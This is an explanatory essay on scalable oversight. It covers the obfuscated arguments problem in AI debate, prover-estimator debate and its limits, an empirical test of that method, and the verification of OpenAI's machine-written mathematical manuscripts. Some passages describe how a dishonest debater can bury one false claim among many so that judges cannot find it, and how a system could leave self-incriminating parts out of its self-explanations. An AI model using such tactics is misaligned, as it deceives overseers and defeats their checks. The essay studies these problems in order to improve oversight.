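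An explanation of how a method works can show in advance where a distribution shift will cause problems. Someone who knows why the Fermat test works can determine which composite numbers will pass it, while testing randomly chosen numbers would reveal few of them. But if a system with its own aims explains its own method, it could leave out anything that would make people distrust it. Researchers would have to get the explanation by other means, and it would have to cover the part of the system that pursues those aims.

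### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate was meant to let people check very long arguments. One AI system makes a claim and splits it into smaller claims that together imply it. Its opponent picks one to challenge as false, and they split that claim in turn, until they reach one that a human judge can check. The judge has to follow only one branch of the argument.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way to defeat this, called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, and two more rounds of splitting produce 1,000 small claims, exactly one of which is false. The honest opponent knows that the main claim is false but doesn't know which small claim is. It has a one in ten chance of picking the right branch in each round, so it reaches the false claim in one debate out of 1,000. In the other 999, the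 judge checks a claim that is true, just as when the whole argument is sound.

The Miller–Rabin test, for example, can quickly show that a product of two enormous primes is not prime, usually without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime because it has no factor in this range, none in the next, and so on. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither can say which without factoring the number, and no fast method for doing that is known.

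A judge might learn to distrust this trick. But Barnes and Christiano were more worried because human debaters had done something similar with ordinary physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. Checking every claim seemed to be the only way to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano acknowledged they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws more easily.

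Honest debaters can produce arguments that look just as suspicious. A physicist may reach a correct answer through intuition built up over many problems, but has to defend it with a long chain of steps that the judge can follow, so the argument differs from the reasoning that produced the belief. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate suits knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning better than knowledge gained by finding patterns in data.

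Requiring both sides to write out their whole argument would avoid the problem, but only for arguments short enough to write out. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of the things debate would need to make advanced AI safe.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, answers the question and splits claims as before. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. A round works like this:

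1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, which together imply a new probability for the current claim.
3. The prover gains if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The estimator's payoff is the reverse.
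4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims for the next round.

In the last round, the judge's verdict takes the place of the new probability.

Suppose again that one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true and also says that exactly one is false, so its estimates still imply that the main claim is false. The prover picks a claim and says that 90 percent is too low. If the judge checks the claim, the prover gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, which averages to zero. It would also average zero by saying "too high". The prover can gain on average only if it has a better idea than the estimator of where the flaw is.

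Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a minimum average reward against any estimator if its argument meets two conditions. They also prove that for any prover whose answers are usually wrong, some estimator with only moderately more computing power can keep the prover's average reward close to zero. So if the two conditions hold and training reaches the right equilibrium, the prover answers almost all questions correctly.

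One condition is that the honest prover can correctly answer every smaller claim that comes up. The other is that the argument is stable. If each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that such errors change the conclusion must be at most ρ·ε, where ρ is a fixed number. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

If 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If a random ten were wrong, each of the 40 would have a 25 percent chance of being wrong, and the majority would certainly disappear, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten necessary steps fails if even one is wrong. If one random step were wrong, each would have a 10 percent chance of being the wrong one, and the proof would certainly fail, so ρ is 10.

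The number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Three rounds require about 64 debates with ρ = 4 and 1,000 with ρ = 10. With ρ = 10, this is no better than picking among ten claims at random in each round.

An honest prover may lose if its only argument is unstable, but instability doesn't help a dishonest prover, so the rules err on the side of rejecting true answers rather than accepting false ones. Mathematical proofs are typically unstable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical claims separately, with proofs that a computer can check.

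The guarantee has other limits. The bound on the estimator's computing power grows more than eightfold with each claim added to a round, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so real training would have to find a good estimator some other way. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

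*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is a shorter presentation of the work. In a comment on it, Barnes praised the formal achievement but said it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. This seems right, since nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the method by training two copies of a Llama model with about a billion weights to debate questions about long passages of text, with larger language models in place of the human judge. The debates did not reliably lead to truthful reasoning. The provers either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's equilibrium and what gradient-based training can find, and argue that small scale is not the only cause. But because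 the models were so small, the experiment is weak evidence about larger ones. It was also not an exact test of the theorem, because the estimator learned from the judge's verdicts on individual claims instead of the payoffs in the original rules.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from a test with about 4,000 problems. Many have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

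Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to trust the model or know how it found the argument. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. The check also can't show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out.

According to Techno-Science, about 42 percent of the main results have a formal proof, so more than half lack this protection. The day after publication, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others, because one of the three contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. These 17 make up 2.4 percent of the manuscripts, but that figure covers only problems found within a day and is weak evidence of the true error rate.

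Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only one with a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he worries that some of the proofs Lean has not checked may contain serious errors.

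The model's track record can't establish how reliable its unchecked proofs are. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. Sutherland wants it to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Even if it did, the model's record on proofs checked in Lean would not show how often the unchecked ones are wrong, because the two groups may differ in difficulty.

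There is even less information about how the model found its results. OpenAI released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families, and International Business Times reports that the company did not publish the prompts. Two prominent results, one on the Riemann zeta function and one on a case of the Hodge conjecture, did not come from the standard procedure that produced most of the collection. This does not settle whether their proofs are correct.

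In August, OpenAI had made a smaller but more complete release of ten results from its Astra model. Quartz (2026) reports that Lean had verified every step of all ten proofs. Each result came with a model's narration of its thinking, according to an OpenAI statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. These narrations are self-reports, and Lean's verification does not cover them.

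A proof explains why a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it need not explain why the model tried that approach. A proof that a computer accepts may also be hard for people to follow. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences to help mathematicians understand the results.
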